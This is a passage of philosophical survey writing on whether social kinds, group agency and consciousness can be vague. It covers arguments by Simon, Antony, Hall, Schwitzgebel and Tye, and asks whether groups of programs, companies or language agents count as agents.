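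The villages are the clearest example, because nobody ever settled who owned the forest. Scientology is a less clear example, because people can dispute a case that isn't borderline. Brännmark counts it as borderline, but this follows only if being a church depends on all these people's views taken together. He leaves open whether any of this is metaphysical indeterminacy, since its ultimate source might still be our ideas.

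### Whether shared attitudes rule out vagueness

*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that attitudes could not produce vagueness in the way Richardson and Brännmark suppose. Its target is the view that shared attitudes fix the conditions for being money, a marriage and so on. For money, the argument is:

1. If our shared attitudes fix what counts as money, we can't be ignorant or mistaken about what counts as money.
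2. If vagueness comes from language, it is unclear what "money" applies to, which conflicts with line 1.
3. If vagueness is ignorance of a cutoff, it conflicts with line 1 directly.
4. If vagueness is in the world, money must inherit it from vague judgments about money, which lines 2 and 3 have ruled out.
5. Therefore, if our shared attitudes fix what counts as money, money isn't vague.

But money does seem vague. Cigarettes and shells have both served as money, and people accept some assets in payment much more readily than others. The article concludes that shared attitudes don't fix what counts as money. It adds that leaving the decision to experts wouldn't help, because they would then be infallible about what counts as money, and in fact they disagree. For example, the European Central Bank counts shares in money market funds as money in its statistics, and the Bank of England doesn't.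 This example is weaker than it looks, because the two banks use different definitions, and both could be precise.

The first line is the weakest. It draws on *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), where Thomasson claims only that we are protected from "certain possibilities of ignorance and error" about our own institutions. Suppose the members of a tennis club agree that people who live nearby may join. They can't be wrong about what their rule is, and they may never misjudge a clear case. But they can see that the rule doesn't settle whether someone four miles away may join. So they can know everything the rule settles without having an answer to every question about who may join. Fine's rule for "nice" numbers is similar, since someone who knows the whole rule knows that it doesn't settle whether 14 is nice.

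An epistemicist can also reject the first line by saying that the members know their rule uses the word "nearby" but don't know exactly what distance the word picks out. Vague attitudes can therefore fix a vague boundary on either theory. The article allows that people have vague attitudes, but says that its opponents can't allow this because they are committed to infallible knowledge of every case. This is a good objection to anyone who claims such knowledge, but others can hold that attitudes fix the conditions without claiming it.

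### Agency as a cluster of properties

On the article's preferred view, which follows the philosopher Richard Boyd, social categories are clusters of properties. The properties in a cluster tend to occur together because something keeps them together, but no single one has to be present. Money, for example, tends to be widely accepted, easy to divide and good at holding its value, partly because central banks and market customs keep it that way. Something with only some of these properties is likely to be a borderline case of money.

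Agency fits this pattern fairly well. People who work towards shared goals have a reason to pool what they know and need to correct one another's mistakes to reach those goals. Managers and auditors strengthen these links in a company. The relief charities that share goals but not files, and the fishing crews that share data but not goals, have only part of the cluster. The engineers in the coupling series can add as much or as little of the cluster as they like, and so create groups that would seldom arise otherwise.

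The cluster theory makes borderline cases unsurprising, but it doesn't explain what is true of them. As the article notes, it is compatible with all the main accounts of vagueness. It doesn't guarantee vagueness either, since someone could define an agent as anything with at least four of six listed properties. Clusters also don't count against the view that attitudes fix social categories, because people may classify by similarity, as Brännmark says.

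Clusters help separate what is real about agency from what depends on our words. *Real Kinds in Real Time* gives the example of military drone operators, who resemble one another because of their training and working conditions. They are a real kind of person, but who decides the kind's exact borders is a further question. Franda argues in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries* that social categories can exist without natural boundaries independent of our thought. Likewise, there may be a real difference between a well-run company and a crowd, with real causes, even if speakers decide where "agent" stops applying.

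### Accepting that a group is an agent

*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* draws on a classification from *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, which sorts social kinds by how much they depend on people's attitudes. A recession can happen even if nobody has the concept of one. Other kinds exist only because people have attitudes towards the kind in general, and some also require attitudes towards each instance, as when a society recognises a particular person as prime minister.

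On the working definition, being an agent is more like being a recession, which doesn't depend on anyone recognizing it as one. Suppose twenty rival shopkeepers sign a declaration that they are now one agent, then go on setting their own prices and ignoring one another. The declaration doesn't make them any more of an agent. A court could treat them as one legal person, but that would be a legal status, not agency. Conversely, the programs at stage 1,000 are a group agent whether or not any of them represents the group as an agent.

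Acceptance can still help to create a group agent. Members who think of themselves as parts of one agent may start to act on its aims, and this behaviour can make them one agent. They can also decide what counts as the group's view. Epstein, in *Social Ontology*, distinguishes what sets up a social category from what it takes to belong to it. Members can set up a voting rule by agreement, and a later vote can then count as the group's decision even if many of them voted against it.

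A group's rule for making decisions can be vague. Suppose 80 residents run a housing co-operative and have agreed that a meeting can decide for everyone if "enough" residents attend. Thirty-one turn up and vote to sell the garden. It may be indeterminate whether the co-operative has decided to sell. Making the word "agent" precise wouldn't settle this, because the indeterminacy comes from the residents' rule. One such vote doesn't put the co-operative's agency in question, but if nearly all its votes were like this, it could be indeterminate whether it had enough aims of its own to be an agent.

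This is the best case for locating some of the indeterminacy in the group. The residents govern themselves by a rule that contains the word "enough", so even an outsider who described them in perfectly precise language would have to report that their rule leaves the matter open. A critic can still say that the indeterminacy comes from a word, but that word is part of how the group works. At stage 500, by contrast, an exact rule combines the programs' judgments, and the only vague word is one we use to describe the group.

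If the residents disagree about whether the co-operative is an agent, the consequences depend on what they do. If they all abide by its votes, they disagree only about a theory. If the doubters start to ignore the votes, the co-operative's aims explain less and less of what happens, and it may become a borderline case of an agent.

Someone who thinks that acceptance alone makes a group an agent has a harder problem. They must say how many of the 80 residents have to accept that the co-operative is an agent, and no number is an obvious choice. If outsiders' opinions count too, as they do for Brännmark's churches, they must also say which outsiders. And on this view, if enough residents came to believe that groups are never agents, the co-operative would stop being an agent, even if it went on collecting rent and repairing the roof as before.

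## Arguments that consciousness cannot be vague

Many philosophers who accept borderline mountains and borderline club members still think that a creature either feels something or feels nothing. Schwitzgebel now defends borderline consciousness, but he used to find the idea baffling. In his 2009 blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he doubted that there was a sharp line among the ancestors from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. Yet he couldn't imagine how it could be vague whether one of them had experiences, though he could imagine a bottle that was a borderline case of being in a backpack.

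### Vague, faint and borderline experiences

A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that creature. Schwitzgebel's examples of experiences include the mild pain you feel when you pinch the back of your hand and what you see as you look around. The processes that keep you balanced while you walk are not experiences.

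Experiences can have vague content. You can picture a speckled hen without picturing an exact number of speckles, but picturing it definitely feels like something. Simon points out in *Vagueness and Zombies* that it can also be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but the sensation is an experience either way.

Experiences can also be more or less intense. Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all. He treats "phenomenally conscious" as a minimum-standard adjective, like "bent".

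It is much more controversial to say that it can be borderline whether there is any experience at all. Suppose a patient is coming round from an anaesthetic. She will soon have confused thoughts and perhaps a faint pain, which are experiences. But there might be an earlier moment when it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that she is experiencing anything. Simon accepts that experiences can be vague or faint, but denies that there could be such a moment.

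### Antony on conceiving borderline cases

We know roughly where the borderline cases of "child" lie. A fifteen-year-old may be one, but we can't seriously imagine that a seventy-year-old is. By contrast, we can imagine that only humans are conscious, that the boundary of "conscious creature" lies somewhere near fish, or that everything is conscious. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, takes this difference as a sign that the concept "conscious creature" isn't really vague. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, replies that Antony never explains why every vague concept must have its borderline cases in a familiar region. We expect scientists to find out more about which creatures are conscious, so it isn't surprising that we can imagine the boundary in many places.

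Antony (2008), in *Are Our Concepts conscious state and conscious creature Vague?*, presents four conditions we must meet to conceive of borderline cases of anything, and argues that we can't meet all of them for conscious states. Chin concentrates on a requirement that clear cases, borderline cases and clear non-cases share some features. To imagine borderline baldness, we picture a row of people who all have heads, with the amount of hair changing along the row. To imagine borderline consciousness, we would need a similar row of mental states.

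Antony argues that no feature of the states in this row could play the role that hair plays in baldness. Some features, such as having a felt quality, imply that a state is conscious, so the states at the non-conscious end couldn't have them. Neural features, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, don't imply this, but Antony concludes that they can't be part of our ordinary concept of consciousness. That concept is neutral about whether experience is physical, since Descartes and his materialist opponents could use it to disagree. Intensity and duration can't play the role either, because a weak and brief experience is still an experience.

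Chin answers that we can attribute neural features to conscious states without assuming that experience is physical. Property dualists, who think experiences have both physical and non-physical properties, can agree that the patient's neurons fire more as the anaesthetic wears off. This seems right, but a series of brain states is less useful than a series of balding men. Anyone who can see how much hair a man has can see why he is a borderline case of baldness, but someone could know exactly how active the patient's brain is and still have no idea whether she is a borderline case of consciousness.

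Antony allows that our concept of consciousness could change. People once thought of life as all or nothing, and biologists replaced this concept with a vague one. But he thinks materialists must explain consciousness about as well as biologists explained life before we revise our concept of it. Until then, he thinks, the sharp concept gives us a reason to reject theories on which consciousness is vague. Chin objects that, by this standard, early biologists had a good reason to give up their theories before these became convincing.

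Schwitzgebel adds that we can refer to something without understanding its boundaries. In 1500, people might have thought there were many cases between lead and gold, and that nothing could be on the border of being alive. They would have been wrong about both, but they could still talk about gold and living things.

### Simon's argument from zombies

A zombie, in this debate, is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious human being but has no experiences. It complains of headaches and avoids hot stoves, but feels nothing. Simon's argument runs roughly as follows:

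1. For every borderline case of any word, there is a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker why the case is borderline.
2. Zombies are conceivable.
3. So no purely physical description can show why something is a borderline case of "conscious".
4. No other description can show this either.
5. Therefore, "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Al, a man who is five feet ten inches tall, is an ordinary example of line 1. If we learn his height, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of European men of ordinary size. Describing him only as "borderline tall" would not be enough, because it doesn't show why he is a borderline case.

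The case of the patient coming round shows how line 3 follows. If zombies are conceivable, a complete physical description of her at one moment doesn't rule out that she is a zombie. A zombie clearly isn't conscious, so the description can't show that she is a borderline case. The same is true of a physical description of a fish, a foetus or a sleeper.

Simon's argument needs only the claim that nobody could work out from the physical facts alone that a creature has experiences. Physicalists therefore can't answer it by accepting that zombies are conceivable but denying that they are possible, as many do with other arguments against physicalism. A physicalist who thinks we could work out from a full physical description that a creature has experiences can reject line 2.

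Simon has no general proof of line 4, so he goes through the descriptions that other philosophers have suggested. We might say that the patient is either in pain or feels nothing, and that it is borderline whether she is in pain. But then we need a description that shows why she is a borderline case of being in pain, which is just as hard to find. Michael Tye suggests someone who listens through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds until she is unsure whether she heard anything. Simon replies that her experience of the sounds could stop at an exact point, even if she can't tell where.

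He admits that suitable descriptions might exist in a vocabulary nobody has invented yet. He also makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, while consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If we had concepts for these inner natures, we might see why a creature was a borderline case.

Line 1 is harder to accept than it looks, and Simon defends it by distinguishing vagueness from other kinds of indeterminacy. Saul Kripke raised the possibility that nothing settles whether "plus" means addition or a rule that gives different answers for sums nobody has worked out. Even if this were so, we wouldn't call "plus" vague, because no ordinary speaker could be expected to notice the indeterminacy. Simon concludes that competent speakers can be sensitive to vagueness.

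Schwitzgebel objects that Simon is too quick to infer from our inability to describe borderline cases that there probably are none. Our concept of consciousness may be too limited to describe them. Simon could answer that an in-between status would not count as vagueness if no competent speaker could ever respond to it. But he leaves open that "conscious" is indeterminate in some other way, which makes his conclusion weaker than it first appears. People who say that a creature must either feel something or feel nothing deny other kinds of indeterminacy too, and Simon's argument doesn't show that they are right.

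### Hall's reply

Geoffrey Hall criticises both Antony and Simon in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022). His reply to Simon is that line 1 would make higher-order vagueness impossible. Applied to "tall", the reasoning begins like this:

1. If a man is a borderline case of "tall", a competent speaker could know that he is.
2. Nobody can know something that is itself a borderline matter.
3. So if a man is a borderline case of "tall", it isn't a borderline matter whether he is one.

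Suppose Ben is slightly taller than Al, and it is a borderline matter whether he is a borderline case of "tall". By the second line, nobody could know that he is a borderline case, so by the first line, he isn't one. But Simon's premise covers every word, including "borderline tall". So a competent speaker could also know that Ben's status is a borderline matter, follow the same reasoning, and come to know that he isn't a borderline case. What she knows can't be a borderline matter, which contradicts what we supposed about Ben.

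If this is right, it can never be borderline whether a case is borderline. Yet there seems to be no exact height at which men stop being borderline tall. The second line is hard to reject, since epistemicists think borderline matters are unknowable, and supervaluationists think we can know only what is true on every precisification. So the first line, which comes from Simon, is the obvious one to give up.

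Simon might answer that, on his view, competent speakers needn't know which cases are borderline, as long as they respond to them appropriately, for example by withholding judgment. But he also suggests that a fully competent speaker would know which responses are appropriate. If those responses were appropriate only for borderline cases, she could tell which cases are borderline, and Hall could restate his argument in terms of such a speaker.

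Simon's best answer is probably that it can be vague which responses are appropriate. Even an ideal speaker might then be unable to tell whether Ben is a borderline case. Simon could still say that Ben's status would follow from his height and a complete list of the rules for using "tall". If zombies are conceivable, no list of rules for "conscious" would let us work out from a physical description that the patient is borderline conscious. This answer keeps much of the argument but weakens the reason for believing it, because if an ideal speaker can miss some borderline cases of "tall", it is less clear why every borderline case of "conscious" should have a description that reveals that it is borderline.

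Simon could also limit his premise to clear borderline cases, but then he would have shown only that consciousness has no *clear* borderline cases. It might still be vague whether the patient is conscious, vague whether this is vague, and so on without end. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hall explores how consciousness could be vague at every level in this way, which would prevent anyone from definitely knowing about its borderline cases.

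### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by elimination, using the same four options that arose for the coupling series. He rules out the views that nothing is conscious, that everything is, and that a sharp line separates what is conscious from what isn't, which leaves borderline cases. He assumes that consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes.

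Few people believe that nothing is conscious or that everything is, and even those who do may have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. If every electron is conscious, we can still ask whether every pair of electrons and every scattered collection of particles is conscious too. If only some collections are, the line between them and the rest must be either sharp or vague. Philosophers who deny that consciousness exists usually mean that nothing fits a certain philosophical idea of it, such as the idea that it is immaterial. They still need a word for the ordinary difference between a person in pain and a person in dreamless sleep, and that word will either have borderline cases or not.

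The main alternative to vagueness is a sharp line between being conscious and not being conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that most scientific theories connect consciousness with something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for instance, information becomes conscious when it is widely available across the brain, to systems such as memory, speech and planning. Nothing in these theories suggests an exact number of systems the information must reach, or an exact length of time it must stay available.

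A defender of a sharp line could still say that consciousness arrives suddenly, as ice forms when water reaches freezing point. Many properties of water change together when it freezes, so if consciousness starts in a similar way, we should expect memory, attention and behaviour to change suddenly at the same moment. A lot does change when people wake up, but waking isn't the start of consciousness, because people have experiences in dreams. They report dreams from several stages of sleep, and some apparently have experiences under general anaesthetic. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that one sudden, coordinated change always separates conscious states from other states.

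If consciousness instead arrived suddenly while almost nothing else changed, it would seem to have hardly any effect on what we think and do. It would also be hard to explain how consciousness could change so much when the brain processes it depends on had barely changed.

These objections apply to a large jump, but a defender of a sharp line could say the jump is tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. Someone with a single penny can buy almost nothing, but they still have some money. Similarly, we can imagine the visual field shrinking to one grey dot, which then disappears. The dot would be the smallest possible visual experience, and there would be a sharp line between having it and having none. We wouldn't expect such a small difference to show up in behaviour.

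Schwitzgebel asks which animal would experience only a grey dot. A lizard can see a good deal, so if it has visual experiences, they are presumably more detailed than that. The same goes for ants and snails. If we keep looking for simpler systems, we may end up agreeing with David Chalmers that the simplest experiences might belong to something like a thermostat. Otherwise, we have to suppose that some animal with rich senses experiences nothing but a dot.

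The second possibility is less strange than Schwitzgebel suggests, because much of perception may be unconscious. He notes that if researchers show people an image for 30 milliseconds and then cover it with another, most people don't consciously see the first image, though it can still influence what they do later. Nearly all of an animal's vision might be unconscious in this way. At 200 milliseconds, most people consciously see the image. Schwitzgebel thinks some durations in between may produce borderline experiences, while a defender of the Luminous Penny View would say that each image produces either a very slight experience or none.

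### Trying to imagine a borderline experience

We can imagine that a snail has dim experiences, or that it has none, but we can't seem to imagine anything in between. As soon as we try to imagine how an in-between state would feel, we have imagined an experience. Schwitzgebel agrees, but thinks that trying to imagine what a borderline state is like is self-defeating, because if there were a determinate answer, the state would be determinately conscious. Similarly, someone who looks through a filter that shows only clearly bald people will never see a borderline bald man, but would be wrong to conclude that there aren't any.

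He thinks a better theory of consciousness would make borderline cases easier to understand. Suppose scientists discovered that information is determinately conscious in a workspace of 5,000 units and determinately not conscious in one of 4,000, with no sudden change between the two. They could then study brains with workspaces of 4,258 or 4,640 units. After a while, these cases might seem no more mysterious than borderline baldness, even though nobody could imagine them from the inside.

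Schwitzgebel also considers the worry that some bald men are closer to the border than others, while all conscious states seem equally conscious. He replies that not every vague word has clear cases at different distances from its border. Cars, lorries and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of "vehicle", but a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline case.

This is a good answer to people who reject borderline consciousness only because they can't imagine what it would be like. It is less effective against Simon, who would accept any description that showed why a state was borderline, even if it didn't help us imagine the state from the inside. To answer him, Schwitzgebel has to rely on the claim that our present concept of consciousness is too limited to provide such a description.

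### Tye's paradox

Tye argued for years that consciousness is vague, but in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) he argues that there are good reasons to think it is vague and good reasons to think it is not. If consciousness is physical, or depends on something physical, it should have borderline cases, because the relevant physical states do. But we can't conceive of any borderline cases, and Tye thinks the best explanation is that consciousness is sharp.

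Tye's solution is to distinguish a basic property, which he calls consciousness*, from the richer consciousness of people and animals. Consciousness* is a feeling without content that belongs to every fundamental particle. It has no borderline cases because there is no stage at which it first appears. The richer kind arises when consciousness* passes from the particles to a larger state that represents something and is "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Rocks and trees have no poised representations, so they feel nothing as wholes, although their particles are conscious*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye compares this to a play, which may or may not be elegant as a whole even if every act is.

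The reviewer objects that the original problem comes back. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised. Suppose it is vague whether a state of an earthworm's nervous system is poised. If the state definitely has consciousness* or definitely lacks it, there is a sharp line somewhere that nothing explains, which is what Tye finds unacceptable in ordinary physicalism. If it is indeterminate whether the state has consciousness*, it is also indeterminate whether the worm as a whole feels anything. Schwitzgebel takes Tye to allow that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. But this is hard to combine with Tye's reason for introducing consciousness*, because he says we can't conceive of a borderline conscious worm. Tye also has to accept a new basic property in every particle of the universe.

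The reviewer thinks Tye should not have accepted so quickly that consciousness is sharp. Nagel observed that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it. To imagine a borderline experience this way, we would presumably have to put ourselves in a borderline conscious state, so our attempt would be only a borderline success. We can imagine the same case much more easily from the outside, by thinking of a creature whose representations are only just poised to guide what it does. Tye would say that this isn't a borderline case of consciousness, but someone who thinks that consciousness simply is poised representation will disagree.

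The reviewer also compares consciousness with life. Many people in the nineteenth century would have said that nothing could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force. We no longer believe in a vital force, and we now accept that viruses are borderline cases. Similarly, we may think that consciousness has no borderline cases only because we associate it with something non-physical. Tye replies that if our concept changed in this way, nobody would ever have felt anything, which is absurd. This doesn't follow, because biologists didn't conclude that nothing had ever been alive when they stopped believing in a vital force.

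### What sharp consciousness would cost physicalists

Simon uses the example of a physicalist theory that being conscious is the same as having neurons that oscillate at roughly 40 hertz. "Roughly 40 hertz" has borderline cases, perhaps including 36 hertz. If "conscious" has no borderline cases, the theory is at best approximately true. The physicalist could instead choose an exact lower limit, such as 37.2 hertz, but the theory would not explain why a patient whose neurons oscillated at 37.2 hertz would feel something while one at 37.1 would feel nothing.

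Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of the identity theory and functionalism are false. The identity theory says that conscious states are physical states of the brain, and functionalism defines them by their causes and effects. Both usually rely on complex properties that have borderline cases. A physicalist could look for a basis with perfectly sharp boundaries, such as a jump between quantum states, but few theories of consciousness use one.

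Dualists face a similar difficulty if they think laws of nature connect complex brain states with experiences. Goff argues that if consciousness is sharp and only some large objects are conscious, these laws must be so precise that a slight change to a single particle could determine whether an object has any experiences. He finds this deeply implausible and concludes that a dualist who accepts that vagueness is linguistic should say that all large objects are conscious.

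Physicalists who accept epistemicism can draw a sharp line without any special physics. They can say that "roughly 40 hertz" has an exact limit that nobody can know, and that "conscious" has one too, so the patient starts to feel something at a definite moment. This might satisfy people who insist only that there is always a fact about whether a creature feels anything. It would not satisfy Simon, who denies that "conscious" has any borderline cases, even unknowable ones. It is also hard to believe that using a word slightly differently would have moved the line between feeling and not feeling. Chin quotes Chalmers, who says that we can't define a mouse's experience "into or out of existence".

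David Papineau, a physicalist, thinks that "conscious" is indeterminate in a different way. He thinks the word might refer to a particular kind of brain state or to the role this state plays in thought and behaviour. The two always occur together in humans, so we have never had to distinguish them when using the word. A silicon robot with the same organisation as a human brain would have the role but not the brain state, and there might be no answer to whether it is conscious. Papineau compares this with people who have a word for whale oil and then encounter a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Schwitzgebel doubts that the meaning of "conscious" is unsettled in this way, but says his own argument would still hold as long as each property the word might refer to had borderline cases.

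Physicalists can avoid most of these problems by denying that consciousness is sharp. They would then have to explain why borderline experiences seem impossible, and both Schwitzgebel and Tye's reviewer offer explanations. Physicalists already have to explain why pain doesn't seem to be a brain process, so they are used to rejecting strong intuitions about experience.

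## Whether the arguments about consciousness apply to agency

Most arguments that consciousness is sharp do not show that agency is sharp too, even though people usually attribute both to the same creatures. These arguments rely on special features of experience, so they fail when we replace "conscious" with "agent".

### Describing a borderline agent

Simon holds that every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. The middle of the coupling series is easy to describe in this way. At stage 500, the twenty programs settle half of their decisions through the common record and half on their own, so a group aim explains only about half of what they do. Anyone who understands the word "agent" can see from this why the group is hard to classify.

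Simon considers the objection that his argument would make nearly every word sharp. He answers that "phenomenally conscious" is unusual because so few rules of usage connect it with physical or structural descriptions. "Agent" has many such rules. If a system keeps track of its surroundings, seeks certain outcomes and tries something else when its first plan fails, we have good reason to call it an agent. Someone who calls a system an agent but denies that it does any of these things has probably misunderstood the word. So Simon's reason for thinking that consciousness is sharp doesn't apply to agency.

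Antony argues that no feature of mental states could vary along a row of cases as hair varies along a row of balding men. In the coupling series, the share of joint decisions does vary this way. He also argues that we can imagine the boundary of consciousness almost anywhere. This argument doesn't carry over to agency once we adopt the working definition, because we then can't seriously imagine that the twenty rivals at stage 0 are a group agent. Some philosophers count thermostats as agents and others exclude even companies, which may seem to make the argument stronger for agency than for consciousness. But two people who disagree about thermostats can agree about everything a thermostat does and differ only over what an agent has to be, whereas people who disagree about whether a fish is conscious think they disagree about the fish.

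Our failure to imagine a borderline experience from the inside has no obvious counterpart for agency either. We find out whether a company has goals by reading its minutes and watching what it does, and we can do the same with a company that is only partly organised. Epistemicists can accept this and still believe in a hidden cutoff for agency, as they do for "tall", but they can't support that belief by saying borderline agents are inconceivable.

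### Groups that work in exactly the same way

The counterpart to a zombie case for agency would be two groups that work in exactly the same way, only one of which is an agent. List's *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015) rules this out by definition. On its functionalist account, whether a system is an agent depends only on how it works internally and how it interacts with its environment. If two retailers have identical sets of programs with identical links to identical warehouses, either both sets are agents or neither is.

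The comparison has to include the environment. If engineers copied the programs at stage 1,000 into a computer that isn't connected to any warehouses, the copied programs would still pass the same messages to one another, but one could argue that their record would no longer represent any stock. The copy might then differ from the original in agency. This wouldn't make the copy a zombie, because full descriptions of the two systems would differ in their connections to warehouses.

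An example from John Searle, which Ludwig (2007) discusses in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, looks more like a counterexample. Strangers sitting in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers in an outdoor ballet make exactly the same movements because the choreography requires it. Only the dancers are acting together, although an observer would see no difference. But the two groups would behave differently in other circumstances. If the rain stopped, the strangers might sit down again, while the dancers would carry on. If one dancer fell, the others might adjust their steps to cover the gap. The groups therefore work differently, even if they move alike on those two days. List would add that acting together is not enough to make the dancers a group agent.

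List also distinguishes consciousness as experience from consciousness as awareness, which means having information and being able to use it. He thinks groups can clearly be aware of things, as when the FBI is aware of a fact in an investigation. They can even be awake or asleep in a sense. His university closes its offices during the vacation and sends automatic replies to emails, but it "wakes up" if the press uncovers a scandal. A borderline case is easy to imagine, such as the last afternoon of term, when half the offices have closed. So even "conscious" seems to be vague when it refers to what a system can do, and the arguments for sharpness apply only when it refers to experience.

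### If agency requires consciousness

Some philosophers reject the functionalist definition. Searle holds that "there cannot be a group mind or group consciousness", because all consciousness is in individual brains. Ludwig agrees, and uses this to argue against group agents. He accepts a form of the connection principle, on which every mental state is either conscious or disposed to produce something conscious. Intentions are mental states, so a group that is never conscious can't have intentions of its own. Ludwig allows that conscious groups are conceivable, but sees no reason to think any exist.

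On this kind of view, the possibility of zombies also arises for agency. Leffler (2023), in *Zombies incorporated*, argues that companies plausibly have no experiences and are therefore "zombie agents", which mimic real agents but lack mental states. If he is right, two groups could work exactly alike and differ in agency because only one felt anything.

Other philosophers require an agent's states to have a meaning that doesn't come from someone else. A sign in a shop window means "closed" only because people use it that way, while a shopkeeper's thought that the shop is closed seems to have its meaning on its own. This is close to Velasquez's reason for allowing groups only "as if" intentions. Fourie explains that, in Velasquez's view, we attribute these to a group either by analogy or because a court has declared that it will treat the group as if it had real ones.

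Even if these philosophers are right that agency requires consciousness, and consciousness is sharp, "agent" could still be vague because of its other requirements. For example, suppose an agent is anything that is conscious and pursues its goals coherently enough, and that newborn babies are conscious but no groups are.

| System | Conscious? | Coherent enough? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
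| Newborn baby | Yes | Borderline | Borderline |
| Company | No | Yes | No |
| Programs at stage 500 | No | Borderline | No |

Requiring consciousness makes the company and the programs clear non-agents, but it doesn't help us classify the baby. "Agent" would become sharp only if "coherent enough" were sharp too, or if being conscious guaranteed that a creature was coherent enough. The second is unlikely, because a creature that only ever experienced a single grey dot would be conscious but needn't have any goals.

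This requirement would end the paradox in the coupling series, because the twenty programs together would not be an agent at any stage. But if the individual programs weren't conscious either, they wouldn't be agents, and the retailer's warehouses would contain no artificial agents. Anyone who wants to avoid vague group agents in this way has to accept that conclusion or argue that each program is conscious.

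The requirement of independent meaning may itself be vague. Suppose engineers label one entry in the record "bottled water". At first, the entry is about water only because the engineers say so. Over the years, the programs check it against thousands of deliveries and correct it when it is wrong, until it would keep tracking the water even if someone changed the label. If the entry ever acquires a meaning of its own, there is no obvious moment when it does.

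A vague requirement can also clearly exclude some systems. Fourie describes enactivist theories, which base agency on the organisation of living things. They require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, to have standards set by what it needs to survive, and to regulate its dealings with its environment. Xabier Barandiaran and a co-author conclude that current language models are not agents by these criteria. They could be right even if a dying cell is a borderline case of something that marks itself off from its surroundings.

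List sees little benefit in building consciousness into the definition of an agent. Every agent would then be conscious by definition, but we would have learned nothing about agents, and the definition would be less useful to economists and other social scientists who explain what companies do. He quotes Deborah Tollefsen's remark that anyone who uses such a definition has "ruled out groups from the start". He also cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, in which people were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups. This suggests that the ordinary idea of an intention doesn't include feeling, though a later study found that intuitions about group experience vary somewhat between cultures.

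The same dispute arises over AI systems. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that beliefs and desires require any disposition to have experiences. They discuss language agents, programs that use a language model to store plans and memories as ordinary sentences. Jerry Fodor's theory says that thinking takes place in an inner language, and they say language agents easily meet this condition because "their language of thought is English". But they acknowledge that a psychofunctionalist, who looks for states with the roles that psychologists find in humans, might deny that such systems have beliefs. So philosophers who agree that agents needn't be conscious can still disagree about which systems are agents.

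### Deliberating about whether one is an agent

Most people are certain that they are conscious, and this certainty may make it hard to believe that consciousness has borderline cases. A similar argument is available for agency:

1. Anyone who seriously asks "Am I an agent?" is trying to find the answer.
2. Anyone who is trying to find an answer has a goal and is acting on what they believe in order to reach it.
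3. So anyone who seriously asks whether they are an agent is one.

The argument seems sound on the working definition, and it explains why it would be odd to deliberate for an hour and conclude that one is not an agent. But it shows only that creatures who ask the question are clear cases. Similarly, someone who writes a fluent essay in Portuguese about whether she knows Portuguese clearly knows it. "Knows Portuguese" is still vague, because many people have taken a few lessons and couldn't write the essay.

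It can also be borderline whether someone is deliberating. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic might mumble "Did I do that?" when it is unclear whether she is trying to find anything out. We can't use the argument to determine whether she is an agent at that moment, because it is unclear whether the first line applies to her.

It may even be possible to recognise borderline states in oneself. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, imagine creatures that often pass through borderline conscious states and invent the word "mizzy" for them. These creatures could think about their mizzy periods even though no definite experience corresponds to them. People already talk about their actions in a similar way when they say that they half meant to leave the party early, or that they don't know whether they turned over in bed on purpose. These are borderline actions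 by clear agents. A creature that only ever made movements like these might well be a borderline agent, though it would presumably never ask whether it was one.

The argument is even less helpful for groups. Suppose the programs at stage 500 use the record to settle the question "Are we an agent?", and the answer is yes. Each program has weighed the reasons, so each program is an agent, but we already knew that. To apply the argument to the group, we would have to know that the group itself had deliberated rather than just combined twenty answers. A polling company could combine the answers of twenty pedestrians in the same way without turning them into an agent. Whether the group deliberated is almost the same question as whether it is an agent, so we can't use one to answer the other.

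The word "we" doesn't settle the matter either. Ludwig points out that "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it or that we sang it together, and he argues that even the second meaning doesn't commit us to a group agent. Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss a related problem about creatures on the border between one subject and several. They suggest that if such a creature represents itself as seeing red, the content could be indeterminate between "I am seeing red" and "We are seeing red". An entry in the programs' record that reads "I should order more water" might be indeterminate in the same way, so its singular grammar wouldn't show that a single agent produced it.

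### Counting subjects and counting agents

Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the usual assumption that there must be a definite whole number of conscious subjects in any place, such as six in a seminar room. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that all occur together. Their example is Marcel, who tastes a madeleine, feels the warmth of his tea and remembers his childhood in Combray, all in one combined experience. They argue that experiences don't always form such neat bundles.

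The number of subjects could instead be intermediate or indeterminate. Suppose consciousness depends on the size of a global workspace, and a workspace of 1,000 units supports no subject while a workspace of 2,000 units supports one subject. A workspace of 1,500 units might support exactly half a subject, which would be an intermediate number. Or it might be indeterminate whether it supports one subject or none, which they would represent by listing both possibilities, {0, 1}. They don't choose between these options but report that other philosophers find indeterminate numbers easier to accept than fractions.

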